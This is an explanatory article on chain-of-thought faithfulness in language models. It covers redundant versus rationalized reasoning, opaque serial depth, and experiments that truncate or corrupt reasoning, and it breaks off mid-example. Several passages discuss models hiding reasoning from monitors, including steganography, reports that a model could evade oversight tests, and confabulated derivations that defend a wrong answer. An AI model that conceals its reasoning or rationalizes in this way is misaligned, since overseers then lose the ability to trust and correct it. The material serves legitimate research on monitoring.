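# Redundant and Rationalized Reasoning in Language Models: What It Means When the Answer Is the Same Without the Reasoning

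## How a model can answer with and without written reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question immediately or write out reasoning first, anything from a sentence to many pages. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought (CoT), and an answer given without it a no-CoT answer. Written reasoning began as a prompting technique, but developers now train models to produce it and often let users set how much they want.

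In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model with room to reason might write that Nikola Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943, so he was 86, and element 86 is radon. A capable model that must reply with one word may also answer "radon", which raises the question of what the written reasoning was for.

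The reasoning is rationalized if the model had already settled on radon and wrote the sentences about Tesla to support it. It is redundant if the sentences are a sound derivation of an answer that the model can also work out internally. The text could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the model computes between the question and the answer.

### Inside one forward pass

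A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the token at each position in the text into a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a large model. It then uses these vectors to predict the next token.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In nearly all current language models, which use a design called the transformer, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For example, at the word "died", it can bring in information from the word "Tesla". The second, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately and can add a remembered fact about Tesla. Both parts add their output to the existing vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Its numbers, like the other intermediate numbers the network computes, are called activations, and people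 cannot read them directly as text.

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from bottom to top. At the top layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next, so two hundred tokens of written reasoning take two hundred forward passes. Attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

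### Two routes to the answer

Suppose the model has written its sentences about Tesla and is about to produce the word "radon". It can get the number it needs from the text, because the token "86" is now part of the input. That token has its own vector at the bottom layer, and the final forward pass can start from it. If someone changed the token to "79", a model that relied on the text would probably answer "gold".

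The same information can also come from internal states at earlier positions. While the model was processing the question, its layers may have worked out 86 at the word "died", or even radon, before the model wrote anything. The software stores what attention needs from those states, and attention at the final position can read it directly. Changing "86" to "79" later in the text does not change these states. A no-CoT answer has no written reasoning to draw on, so everything beyond the question itself has to come from these states and the final pass.

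When a model writes out its reasoning, it can use the written text and still work out the answer internally. It also computes activations at each word of the reasoning, and those at "Nikola Tesla was born in" might already encode the answer, radon. As Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the fact that the reasoning comes before the answer does not by itself show that it caused the answer.

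### Why writing adds serial depth

The text and the internal states differ in how long a chain of dependent steps they allow. In a model with 80 layers, each layer can build on the one below, so a single forward pass allows a chain 80 layers long. Attention passes work from one position to later ones, but this doesn't lengthen the chain, because whatever a position has computed by layer 20 is available to later positions only at layer 21 and above. A path through the activations can go up the layers or rightwards along the text but never back down, so it can't pass through more than 80 layers, however long the text is.

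Writing a token lets the model return a result from its last layer to its first. Once the model has written "86", that token becomes input to the first layer, and all 80 layers can process it.

This could matter for the Tesla question. Without writing, the model has to find the age before the layers that can look up an element. If the age emerges at layer 60 and the lookup happens around layer 40 (both numbers are invented), the model fails even though both facts are stored in it. Once "86" is on the page, the lookup can use it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes written steps as a kind of external memory. This memory is narrow, because the model computes thousands of numbers at the top of the stack but sends only a single chosen token back to the bottom.

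*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) turns this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can perform without passing through a step that people can interpret, such as a written token. Counting layers measures this only roughly, because designs differ in what a layer contains. The researchers therefore consider circuits built from elementary operations on one or two numbers, and take the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. They also cap the circuit's size, because a gigantic lookup table could otherwise replace any computation in very few steps. They generally can't find the true minimum, so their figures are upper bounds.

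Much of the depth comes from sums. Adding *n* numbers two at a time takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so wide vectors and long texts add depth only slowly. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and arrive at this approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the vector at each position, and *S* is the number of tokens in the text. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The bound grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with vector length and text length. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the DeepMind calculation gives a bound of 4,370 steps plus 8 log₂ *S*. Even the longest text the model accepts, about 33,000 tokens, raises the bound to only 4,490 steps.

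The count of opaque depth restarts with every written token, so a model that reasons in text for an hour has the same opaque depth as it has in one forward pass at the same text length, even though its total chain of computation grows with each token. Sheffield and colleagues find that opaque depth in open models has risen only slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their measure. Developers have instead lengthened the total chain of computation by having models write more.

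These limits put a fairly high ceiling on what a model can compute without written reasoning. It can perform several thousand elementary steps, and the Tesla question needs only two lookups. But some problems need long serial computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if certain widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, no shallow circuit can solve some planning problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. When such problems are large enough, written reasoning is necessary, meaning that the model could not have given the answer without it. The depth argument does not show that short questions need written reasoning. It also does not show which problems a particular model can solve without it, since a network may not have learned to use the depth it has.

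The ceiling also depends on the model's design. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it emits a token, which multiplies the depth of the loop by the number of repeats. More radical designs, such as Meta's COCONUT, feed the final vector back into the bottom of the network without turning it into a word. Because that vector isn't readable as text, each step adds to the opaque depth.

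Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used it. Raschka explains in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping adds hidden computation before the next token, much as extra ordinary layers would, and does not by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this still allows for a two- or threefold increase in depth over the models just before Astra.

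### How researchers obtain a no-CoT answer

A model trained to reason in writing tends to do so unless something prevents it. Greenblatt describes a typical procedure for preventing it in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). He instructs the model to answer immediately with just the number and no explanation. Before the real question, he includes ten examples, formatted as earlier exchanges in which each problem is followed by only its answer. He then begins the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the model continues from there. Where a provider does not allow such prefilling, he puts "Answer:" at the end of the user's message.

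The same technique works partway through a chain of thought. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, cut the reasoning off at a chosen point, close the reasoning block and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. They note that this measures which answer is available at that point, not when the model decided on it. A model that must answer after one sentence will give some answer, and "radon" might only be its best guess so far.

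Some commercial models have no switch for turning reasoning off, and a provider's interface might not return all the reasoning that took place. Greenblatt met this problem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. He counted a reply as wrong if it came back with reasoning, and he limited replies to 20 tokens. He still estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated his results. When a model reports how many reasoning tokens it used, researchers can check that the number is zero. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) did this for every reply.

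The opposite error is also possible. A prefilled answer slot is an unfamiliar format for many models, so a model may do worse in it than its internal computation would allow.

A correct no-CoT answer is poor evidence of internal reasoning if the question and its answer appeared together in the training data, because the model may have memorized them. Greenblatt rejected several well-known sets of competition problems for this reason. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 80 to 90% of them without written reasoning, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that was working the problems out should do worse on the harder ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) warns that successes can come from memorization or shortcuts, and that failures can come from an artificial set-up.

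A model that answers without written reasoning still doesn't answer quite immediately. The question mark, the formatting of the conversation and the word "Answer:" all come between the question's wording and the reply, and the model can compute at each of those positions.

### Faithfulness

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues take their wording from the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

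Whether an account is faithful to the model's reasoning is separate from whether its facts are true. Every sentence about Tesla's life can be true and the account still unfaithful, if the model recalled "radon" from a trivia page in its training data. A model that miscounts the years, gets 87 and answers "francium" may have given a faithful account of a mistake. An account can also be faithful when the answer formed early. If the activations went from Tesla to 86 to radon, and the text then went through the same steps, the text describes the process correctly even if it did not affect the answer.

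The question matters in practice because AI companies read written reasoning, largely with the help of other models, to oversee what their systems do. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes this as one way to make sure that AI agents do not take unauthorized actions. One argument for it, the depth argument, is that a complicated plan needs a long chain of steps, and a long enough chain has to pass through the text, where a monitor can find it. This argument becomes weaker as models become able to do more in their activations.

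Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI added that Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Greenblatt is more alarmed, and is quoted as writing that Astra appears able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". An overseer who reads a derivation from such a model needs to know whether the derivation would have changed if the facts had been different, or whether the model would have argued just as fluently for a wrong answer.

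## What makes reasoning redundant and what makes it rationalized

Suppose that a model answers "radon" when it must reply at once, and "radon" again after writing its sentences about Tesla. It is tempting to conclude that the sentences were for show. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. The model gives the same answer without the written reasoning.
2. So the answer does not depend on the reasoning.
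3. Reasoning on which the answer does not depend does not show how the model reached it.
4. So the reasoning is a rationalization.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the answer often stays the same when researchers cut the reasoning short or insert errors, so it did not depend on the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) goes further and treats unnecessary reasoning as rationalization, stating that necessity "distinguishes genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalization". Lanham and colleagues are more cautious. They see "no strong reason to believe" that reasoning is faithful if it does not change the answer, but add that it still could be.

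### Where the argument can fail

Getting the same answer without the reasoning can mislead by itself, because on a question with four options, a pure guess will match the reasoned answer about a quarter of the time. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence still, because a model can score the same with and without reasoning while getting different questions right. In tests by Lanham and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy on a set of logic questions by only one point, yet it changed the answer more often there than on six of the other seven tasks.

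A model's answer may depend on its reasoning even if the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed. This can happen when the answer is overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes are each enough to produce it. Similarly, a room with two lamps may stay bright enough to read in when one goes out, even though that lamp had been giving light. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that researchers who study the insides of neural networks already know this problem as self-repair. When they disable one component, a later component makes up for the loss and the output hardly changes.

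Sentences in written reasoning can back each other up, so that removing one leaves the answer unchanged. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning that the model Kimi-K2.5 wrote for school mathematics problems. The answer changed about 1% of the time. Yet the model solved 96% of the problems with reasoning and only 2% without it, so it needed the text as a whole but rarely any single sentence. In the radon case, the backup is in the model's activations instead of in other sentences, but there too an unchanged answer doesn't show that the removed reasoning was unused.

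A model can also use text that it does not need. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models to spot anachronisms. The models mostly kept their answers when dots replaced their reasoning, but each changed its answer more than half the time when the replacement was misleading reasoning. The results with dots show only that the models did not need the text, although Cox and colleagues read them as a sign that the answer does not depend on it.

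A text can show how an answer came about without helping to cause it, just as a thermometer shows a room's temperature without affecting it. For example, a text can match the model's internal steps from Tesla to 86 to radon even when the answer doesn't depend on the text. The third step is therefore wrong to assume that a text must help cause an answer to show how it came about.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, would not call such a text faithful. They require a faithful explanation to meet all four of these conditions: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. This definition makes the third step nearly true by stipulation, and the dispute is partly about what "faithful" should mean. Their definition still has a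 practical basis, because someone who has only the text can't tell an accurate account from an invented one. The text alone is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The last step infers where the text came from based on this lack of evidence, but text that doesn't affect the answer can have other origins. In the discussion below the research post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, one of the researchers remarks that reasoning models write at length even about 2 + 2, and suggests treating such text as a leftover of training. The answer to 2 + 2 needs no defense, so rationalization would not explain that text.

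Experiments can test each of these steps. Researchers can remove or alter the text to see whether the answer depends on it, compare the text with the model's activations to see whether it describes them, and plant a wrong early answer to see whether the text supports it.

### Four ways the text can relate to the answer

An early answer is an answer that the model represents internally before writing it. It may form before the model starts writing or partway through. The table defines four kinds of reasoning by how the question, the early answer, the written reasoning and the final answer affect one another.

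| Kind of reasoning | Definition | What leads to what |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Validly derives the answer and could have changed it, although the model can also reach that answer internally | The question leads to an early answer and, separately, to the written reasoning. Either is enough to produce the final answer. |
| Rationalized | Supports an answer already settled on other grounds, and would have supported a wrong one too | The question, or something else in the prompt, leads to an early answer. The early answer shapes the written reasoning and fixes the final answer, directly or through the text. |
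| Bypassed | Sound or not, has no influence on the final answer | The question leads to an early answer, which produces the final answer. The written reasoning is a side branch that leads nowhere. |
| Biased | Produces the answer, but under the influence of a factor it does not mention | The question and the unmentioned factor together lead to the written reasoning, which produces the final answer. There need not be an early answer. |

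Reasoning can be both rationalized and bypassed, if the model would have given the answer it had already settled on regardless of what the text contained. Redundant reasoning is never bypassed, because by definition it could have changed the answer.

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew simpler diagrams that leave out the early answer. Arrows connect the instruction (which includes the question), the reasoning and the answer. To decide which arrows to draw, they altered one part and checked whether another changed. When they put random errors into GPT-3.5's reasoning, its accuracy fell from 78% to 76% on long additions and from 74% to 2% on school word problems. They therefore drew an arrow from reasoning to answer for the word problems but not for the additions.

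Where the instruction also affects the answer directly, Bao and colleagues suspect that the model is explaining an answer it already believes rather than reasoning. Their three-part diagram can't show whether they are right, because redundant and rationalized reasoning can both have arrows from question to text, from text to answer, and from question straight to answer. The two differ in whether an early answer shapes the text, and the diagram doesn't include an early answer.

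Biased reasoning differs from the other kinds because the answer depends on the reasoning text. Researchers often study it by adding a hint to the question. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint might produce plainly illogical reasoning, add a slight bias that builds up silently, or change the text at one point.

The experiment in *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* favors the slow build-up. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a Stanford professor preferred a certain wrong option, and selected runs in which the model chose that option without mentioning the professor. They then copied the opening sentences of each run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. In general, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose that option, so the text itself carried the hint's influence. The model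 could still have settled on its answer early in the original runs, since text written to defend a settled choice could also sway a model that continues from it.

### Would the reasoning have corrected a wrong answer?

Kyle Cox, one of the three researchers who ran the anachronism tests, compares a model that reaches its answer early to an excellent mathematics student. The student knows the answer to an exam problem on sight, but still writes out the steps and hands in the answer they lead to. The student would give the same answer without the derivation, but it would be odd to call the derivation fake, because it is valid and the student was willing to follow it.

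Now suppose two students remember the wrong answer. One works through the steps, gets a different result and crosses out the first guess. The other is so sure of the remembered answer that she quietly changes a minus sign to a plus so that the steps lead to it. When the remembered answer is right, the two may hand in identical pages. Reasoning is therefore redundant if it would have corrected the early answer had that answer been wrong, and rationalized if it would have justified it anyway.

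Suppose the model's early answer to the Tesla question is gold, which is element 79. If the reasoning is redundant, the model writes the true dates, gets 86 and answers "radon". If it is rationalized, the model might write that Tesla was born in July 1863, which would make him 79 when he died, and answer "gold". The model might also write the true dates, get 86 and answer "gold" anyway, in which case it has bypassed its reasoning. Cox and colleagues call inventing the birth date "confabulation" and giving an answer that doesn't follow from sound premises "non-entailment".

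The comparison is fair only if the intervention changes the early answer and leaves the model's other knowledge the same. If it also made the model believe the 1863 birth date, an honest derivation would lead to gold. This is difficult to test because activations that carry an answer may also carry the facts behind it.

It also allows for degrees. A model might correct its low-confidence early answers and defend its high-confidence ones, or correct mistakes in arithmetic and defend mistakes about people. The same model can therefore produce redundant reasoning on some questions and rationalized reasoning on others, and which kind it produces on a single question may vary from run to run.

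### What researchers mean by "post-hoc"

Papers on this subject often call reasoning "post-hoc", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Lanham and colleagues use the term for reasoning that a model produces after its conclusion "has already been guaranteed". Cox has defined it more narrowly, requiring that the model work out an answer before the reasoning and that this early answer influence the final one.

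If the student remembers the answer and the derivation is certain to reach it too, the result is guaranteed before the student starts writing. The derivation is then post-hoc by Lanham and colleagues' definition, but not by Cox's narrower one, provided that the student hands in whatever the derivation gives, regardless of the remembered answer.

Cox's condition still doesn't isolate rationalization, because an early answer can influence the final answer by shaping the reasoning text, by bypassing it, or as one of two sources that the model weighs against each other. In their 2026 paper, Cox and colleagues return to a broader definition, which requires only that the answer be determined before the reasoning, and test whether that early answer influences the final one as a separate hypothesis.

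Other definitions add further conditions. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reserves the term for steps that a model constructs retroactively to justify a predetermined answer, which is close to what rationalized means here. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines post-hoc reasoning as entirely unnecessary for the answer, and adds that the model traces its apparent reasoning back from the conclusion. The student's derivation meets only the first of these two conditions, because the student did not work backward from a conclusion.

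There is some evidence that redundant reasoning and rationalized reasoning tend to occur in different cases. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a typical assumption that reasoning is post-hoc if the model gives the same answer without it. Researchers then use unchanged answers as a proxy for unfaithfulness. In the paper's experiments, answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model started with a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where the belief was weak. If unchanged answers were a good sign of unfaithfulness, both should have appeared on the same questions.

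### Three senses of a correct trace

A trace is the written reasoning from a single run. Someone who calls a trace correct may mean that it is a valid derivation, that it accurately describes the model's own process, or that it caused the answer. Much of the disagreement about faithfulness comes from treating evidence about one of these properties as evidence about another.

Validity is the easiest to check because a reader needs only the text, but checking it reveals little about the other two. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this precise for a problem with one intermediate step. Let *e*₁ be the question and *e*₂ the written step. The correct answer is *f*₂(*e*₂) when worked out from the step and *f*(*e*₁) when worked out directly from the question. A model reasons stepwise if its answer equals *f*₂(*e*₂) for every pair of question and step,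 including mismatched pairs. It skips the step if its answer always equals *f*(*e*₁).

If the written step in the Tesla question is "79", a stepwise model answers "gold" and a step-skipping model answers "radon". Both answer "radon" when the step is the correct "86", so a consistent chain can't show which kind of model wrote it. A model with a redundant route may fit neither definition, because it has two candidate answers when the text and the internal result disagree, and it may give either one or recheck.

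The paper counts a model as perfectly faithful if it always reasons step by step and writes the right intermediate step. Under this definition, faithfulness means that the answer depends only on the text. nostalgebraist argues that such dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness in the usual, broader sense.

It is not necessary because the text may be a transcript of an earlier internal process that also produces the answer directly. This is to be expected on easy questions, where the model has already computed the answer before it starts to write. It is not sufficient because the answer may depend on something in the text other than its plain meaning. The text could appear to give one argument for the answer while its wording encoded a different, hidden one, a practice called steganography.

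nostalgebraist also doubts that dependence on the text is always desirable, and offers a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice with a machine. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine switches off just before the last word, and you have to finish the sentence. "French" contradicts what your voice has just said, but it is true. A model that gives the right answer after researchers have inserted a mistake into its reasoning is in a similar position, and they may score it as unfaithful for getting the answer right.

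One reply is that models do make such slips on their own. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then later uses 13 without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps literally would not have reached it. Ignoring the slip helped the model get the right answer but made its written reasoning a less accurate account of how it got there. It would have been best to write down the correction.

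Another objection is that these tests are artificial. nostalgebraist notes that text inserted into a model's reasoning may reveal little about the reasoning it writes itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, accept that such edits are unnatural, but point out that deployed models increasingly receive wrong steps they did not write, for example from software tools, retrieved documents or other AI agents. In those settings, it matters a great deal whether the model follows the text.

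Neither reply turns the inserted-mistake test into a test for rationalization. In that test, the early answer is right and the mistake is in the text. Finding out whether a model corrects or defends its early answer requires a wrong early answer and reasoning the model writes freely. A model could disregard an obvious mistake in its text and still abandon a wrong early answer when its own calculation contradicts it, so keeping "French" is not evidence that it would have defended "Italian".

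Reasoning text can also leave things out without stating anything false. A common test labels reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They found that many of the flagged texts were faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. No short account can include everything that happens in thousands of activations, so a reader has to decide which omissions matter. Leaving out a hint that decided the answer is a serious omission even if every sentence is accurate.

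### Performative, decorative and epiphenomenal reasoning

Three other terms are common in recent papers, and all of them can make redundant reasoning sound like pretence. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing this. They measure the gap between how well the answer can be predicted from the model's internal state and how well a monitor can predict it from the text so far. The term therefore concerns disclosure, and it applies both to the student who knows the answer but says nothing until the last line and to the student who fudges the minus sign.

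Decorative reasoning has little or no effect on the answer, although the term's exact meaning depends on the test. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies it to single steps. Its test slightly alters the numbers in a step and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer changes, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes, and a step that scores near zero counts as decorative.

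Altering the earlier steps is a sensible guard against overdetermination, because an intact earlier step could otherwise make up for the damaged one. But it removes only the support that comes from the text. A model that has also worked out the answer internally may keep it in both conditions, so a good derivation can score as decorative. Basu and Chakraborty also use "decorative" for a model's performance on a whole task when the reasoning neither improves accuracy nor contains steps whose removal changes the answer, and redundant reasoning can meet both criteria.

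Jia and Mu contrast decorative reasoning with load-bearing reasoning, which constrains what the model writes next. They say this distinction is separate from whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. Yet they conclude that on easy tasks, where models ignore errors placed in their reasoning, the trace "carries no signal" for a monitor. This repeats the third step of the argument, but reasoning that doesn't constrain what the model writes next can still describe what the model did.

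Some philosophers think conscious experience is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has causes but no effects. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) applies the word to the part of a trace after the commitment boundary, which is the sentence where the model's confidence in its final answer jumps the most. Sentences after this point barely change the probability of the answer. Of the three terms, epiphenomenal is the closest to bypassed, but it covers only the end of a trace. The paper also excludes every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so its results apply to text that follows useful reasoning and not to questions like the one about radon.

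In research on shortening model output, "redundant" can have a different meaning. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) applies the word partly to text that continues after the first correct answer. Redundant reasoning as defined in the table can come entirely before the answer.

### Hard cases

A model might recall "radon" from a trivia page, then write a valid derivation of it from Tesla's dates. The derivation is unfaithful because the answer came from memory. It is still redundant rather than rationalized if the model would have dropped a false memory in favor of the calculated answer. Redundant reasoning can therefore misdescribe how the model reached its answer and still be a good reason to believe that answer.

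How much this should worry a reader depends on the subject. Mathematicians often work backwards from a result they already believe, and the proof is no worse for it. A model defending a false theorem has to make an error somewhere, and a careful checker can find it. But a fluent writer can make a respectable case for or against a job candidate, and checking the steps may not reveal that the conclusion came first.

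**Reasoning used only as a check.** A model may have a good guess and write out the steps to confirm it. In the discussion of *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, one of the researchers argues that this can be useful even when the answer stays the same, because the reasoning might change the answer on perhaps 1 to 10% of similar problems. The check is redundant except on the few problems where the guess is wrong, so a researcher who looks only at runs with right guesses will never see it change the answer.

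This makes it harder to interpret a steady answer probability after a commitment boundary. Scalena and colleagues find that the reasoning after the boundary often contains sentences in which the model questions or rechecks its answer, and they take the steady probability to mean that these sentences have little or no influence. But a check that confirmed the answer would also leave it unchanged. If a check had overturned the answer, the largest jump in probability would probably have come later, and the method would have placed the boundary there. To tell whether the checks work, researchers need runs in which the model had made a mistake before checking.

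A single trace can contain both necessary reasoning and rationalization, so one label for the whole trace would be wrong about part of it. For example, a model might work carefully through a medical question until two diagnoses remain, choose one, and then write a paragraph that mentions only the evidence for that choice. The first part was necessary if the model could not have narrowed the list without it. The last paragraph is a rationalization if the model would have argued just as readily for the other diagnosis.

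Mixtures like this may be common. Zhao and colleagues find that steps that affect the answer are often interleaved with steps that barely affect it in the same trace. It makes more sense to apply the four terms to stretches of text than to whole traces, and to check what early answer the model already had at each point. Sometimes the earlier reasoning produced that answer, and the model began to defend it only afterwards.

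## What removing or altering the reasoning can show

If a model answers "radon" with or without its sentences about Tesla, the answer does not seem to depend on them. Researchers test for such dependence by removing or altering the written reasoning and recording the model's answer. Many of their methods go back to Lanham and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments also shaped how people interpret an unchanged answer.

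### The tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues worked mainly with a chat model of 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. It predates models trained to reason at length, and its reasoning averaged four sentences. The researchers collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests.

To see when an answer became fixed, researchers cut each sample of reasoning off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence of a four-sentence sample as after all four, the last three did not change it.

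In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole people have at least four, which is 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered text. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

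For both experiments, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or the mistake. The score is the area above the curve, which is zero if the answer never changes.

| Test | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
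| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The full reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra samples but on fewer than 10% of those in the three science tests. The model was also most accurate without reasoning on those three tests. Except on TruthfulQA, the scores for cutting the reasoning short fall steadily as accuracy without reasoning rises.

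Another experiment tested whether the wording carried hidden information. A second model, which was not given the question, paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact phrasing probably did not matter. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they recorded only whether the answer with full reasoning differed from the answer with none. On seven of the eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little accuracy from reasoning, and the researchers suspect these models were too weak to use it. On problems that involved adding 2 to 16 numbers,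 answers stayed the same more often in larger models and on easier sums.

Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task. The results could also mean that larger models work out more of these answers internally, which makes more of their written reasoning redundant. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. The researchers say a key limitation is that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning.

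### How much agreement comes from accuracy alone

Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right without written reasoning and 95% right with it (both figures are invented). If being right one way makes being right the other way no more or less likely, the model will be right both ways on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the questions. A researcher who sees the same answer that often might call the reasoning post-hoc, even though neither way of answering influenced the other.

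If a model fails on 10% of questions without reasoning and on 5% with it, the failures cover at most 15% of the questions, so the model must be right both with and without reasoning on at least 85%. That overlap can't exceed 90%, the model's accuracy without reasoning. These limits hold whether or not the two sets of failures are independent, so measuring the overlap adds very little once the two accuracies are known.

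Shared wrong answers are more informative than shared right ones. If the two routes were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.5% of questions, or 50 in a test of 10,000. With three equally tempting wrong options per question, the two wrong answers would match on about 17 of those 50. The model would give 500 wrong answers after reasoning, and if 300 of them matched its wrong answers without reasoning, the two routes would almost certainly have something in common. Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes for the same reason, since two students can both be right because they know the subject, but are less likely to make the same mistake independently.

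Such a match would not show why both routes give the same answer. The early answer might have shaped the reasoning, as in rationalization. But a model that has learned a false birth date for Tesla could reach "gold" by both routes even if it actually worked out the answer in its reasoning. A misleading question or an unusually tempting option could have the same effect.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a related problem in real data. They repeated the comparison of model sizes with three families of openly available models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia. Some small models often gave the same answer with and without reasoning because they favored one letter, such as A, whatever the question was. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning, and counted how often the model chose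 the same letter as before. They then calculated:

corrected score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning ÷ share of letters unchanged by shuffling

The correction sharply lowered the weaker models' scores. Differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% for the original. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure captures faithfulness, and suggest that larger models may already store in their weights the knowledge that the reasoning would supply.

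The correction produces some of that link. When the options are reordered, a perfect model still picks the right one, so with four options it repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time. Its agreement of 100% is divided by 25%, which gives a score of 4. A model that always answers A gets 100% divided by 100%, or 1. The figure of 74% therefore probably overstates how closely unchanged answers track accuracy. But the objection doesn't depend on that figure, because the calculation with 90% and 95% uses no correction.

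### When two causes are each enough

A match between two answers can't show which route produced the answer, even if the match is no accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. An input *X* is either 0 or 1, and two components, *A* and *B*, each copy it. The output *Y* is 1 if at least one of *A* and *B* is 1, and 0 otherwise.

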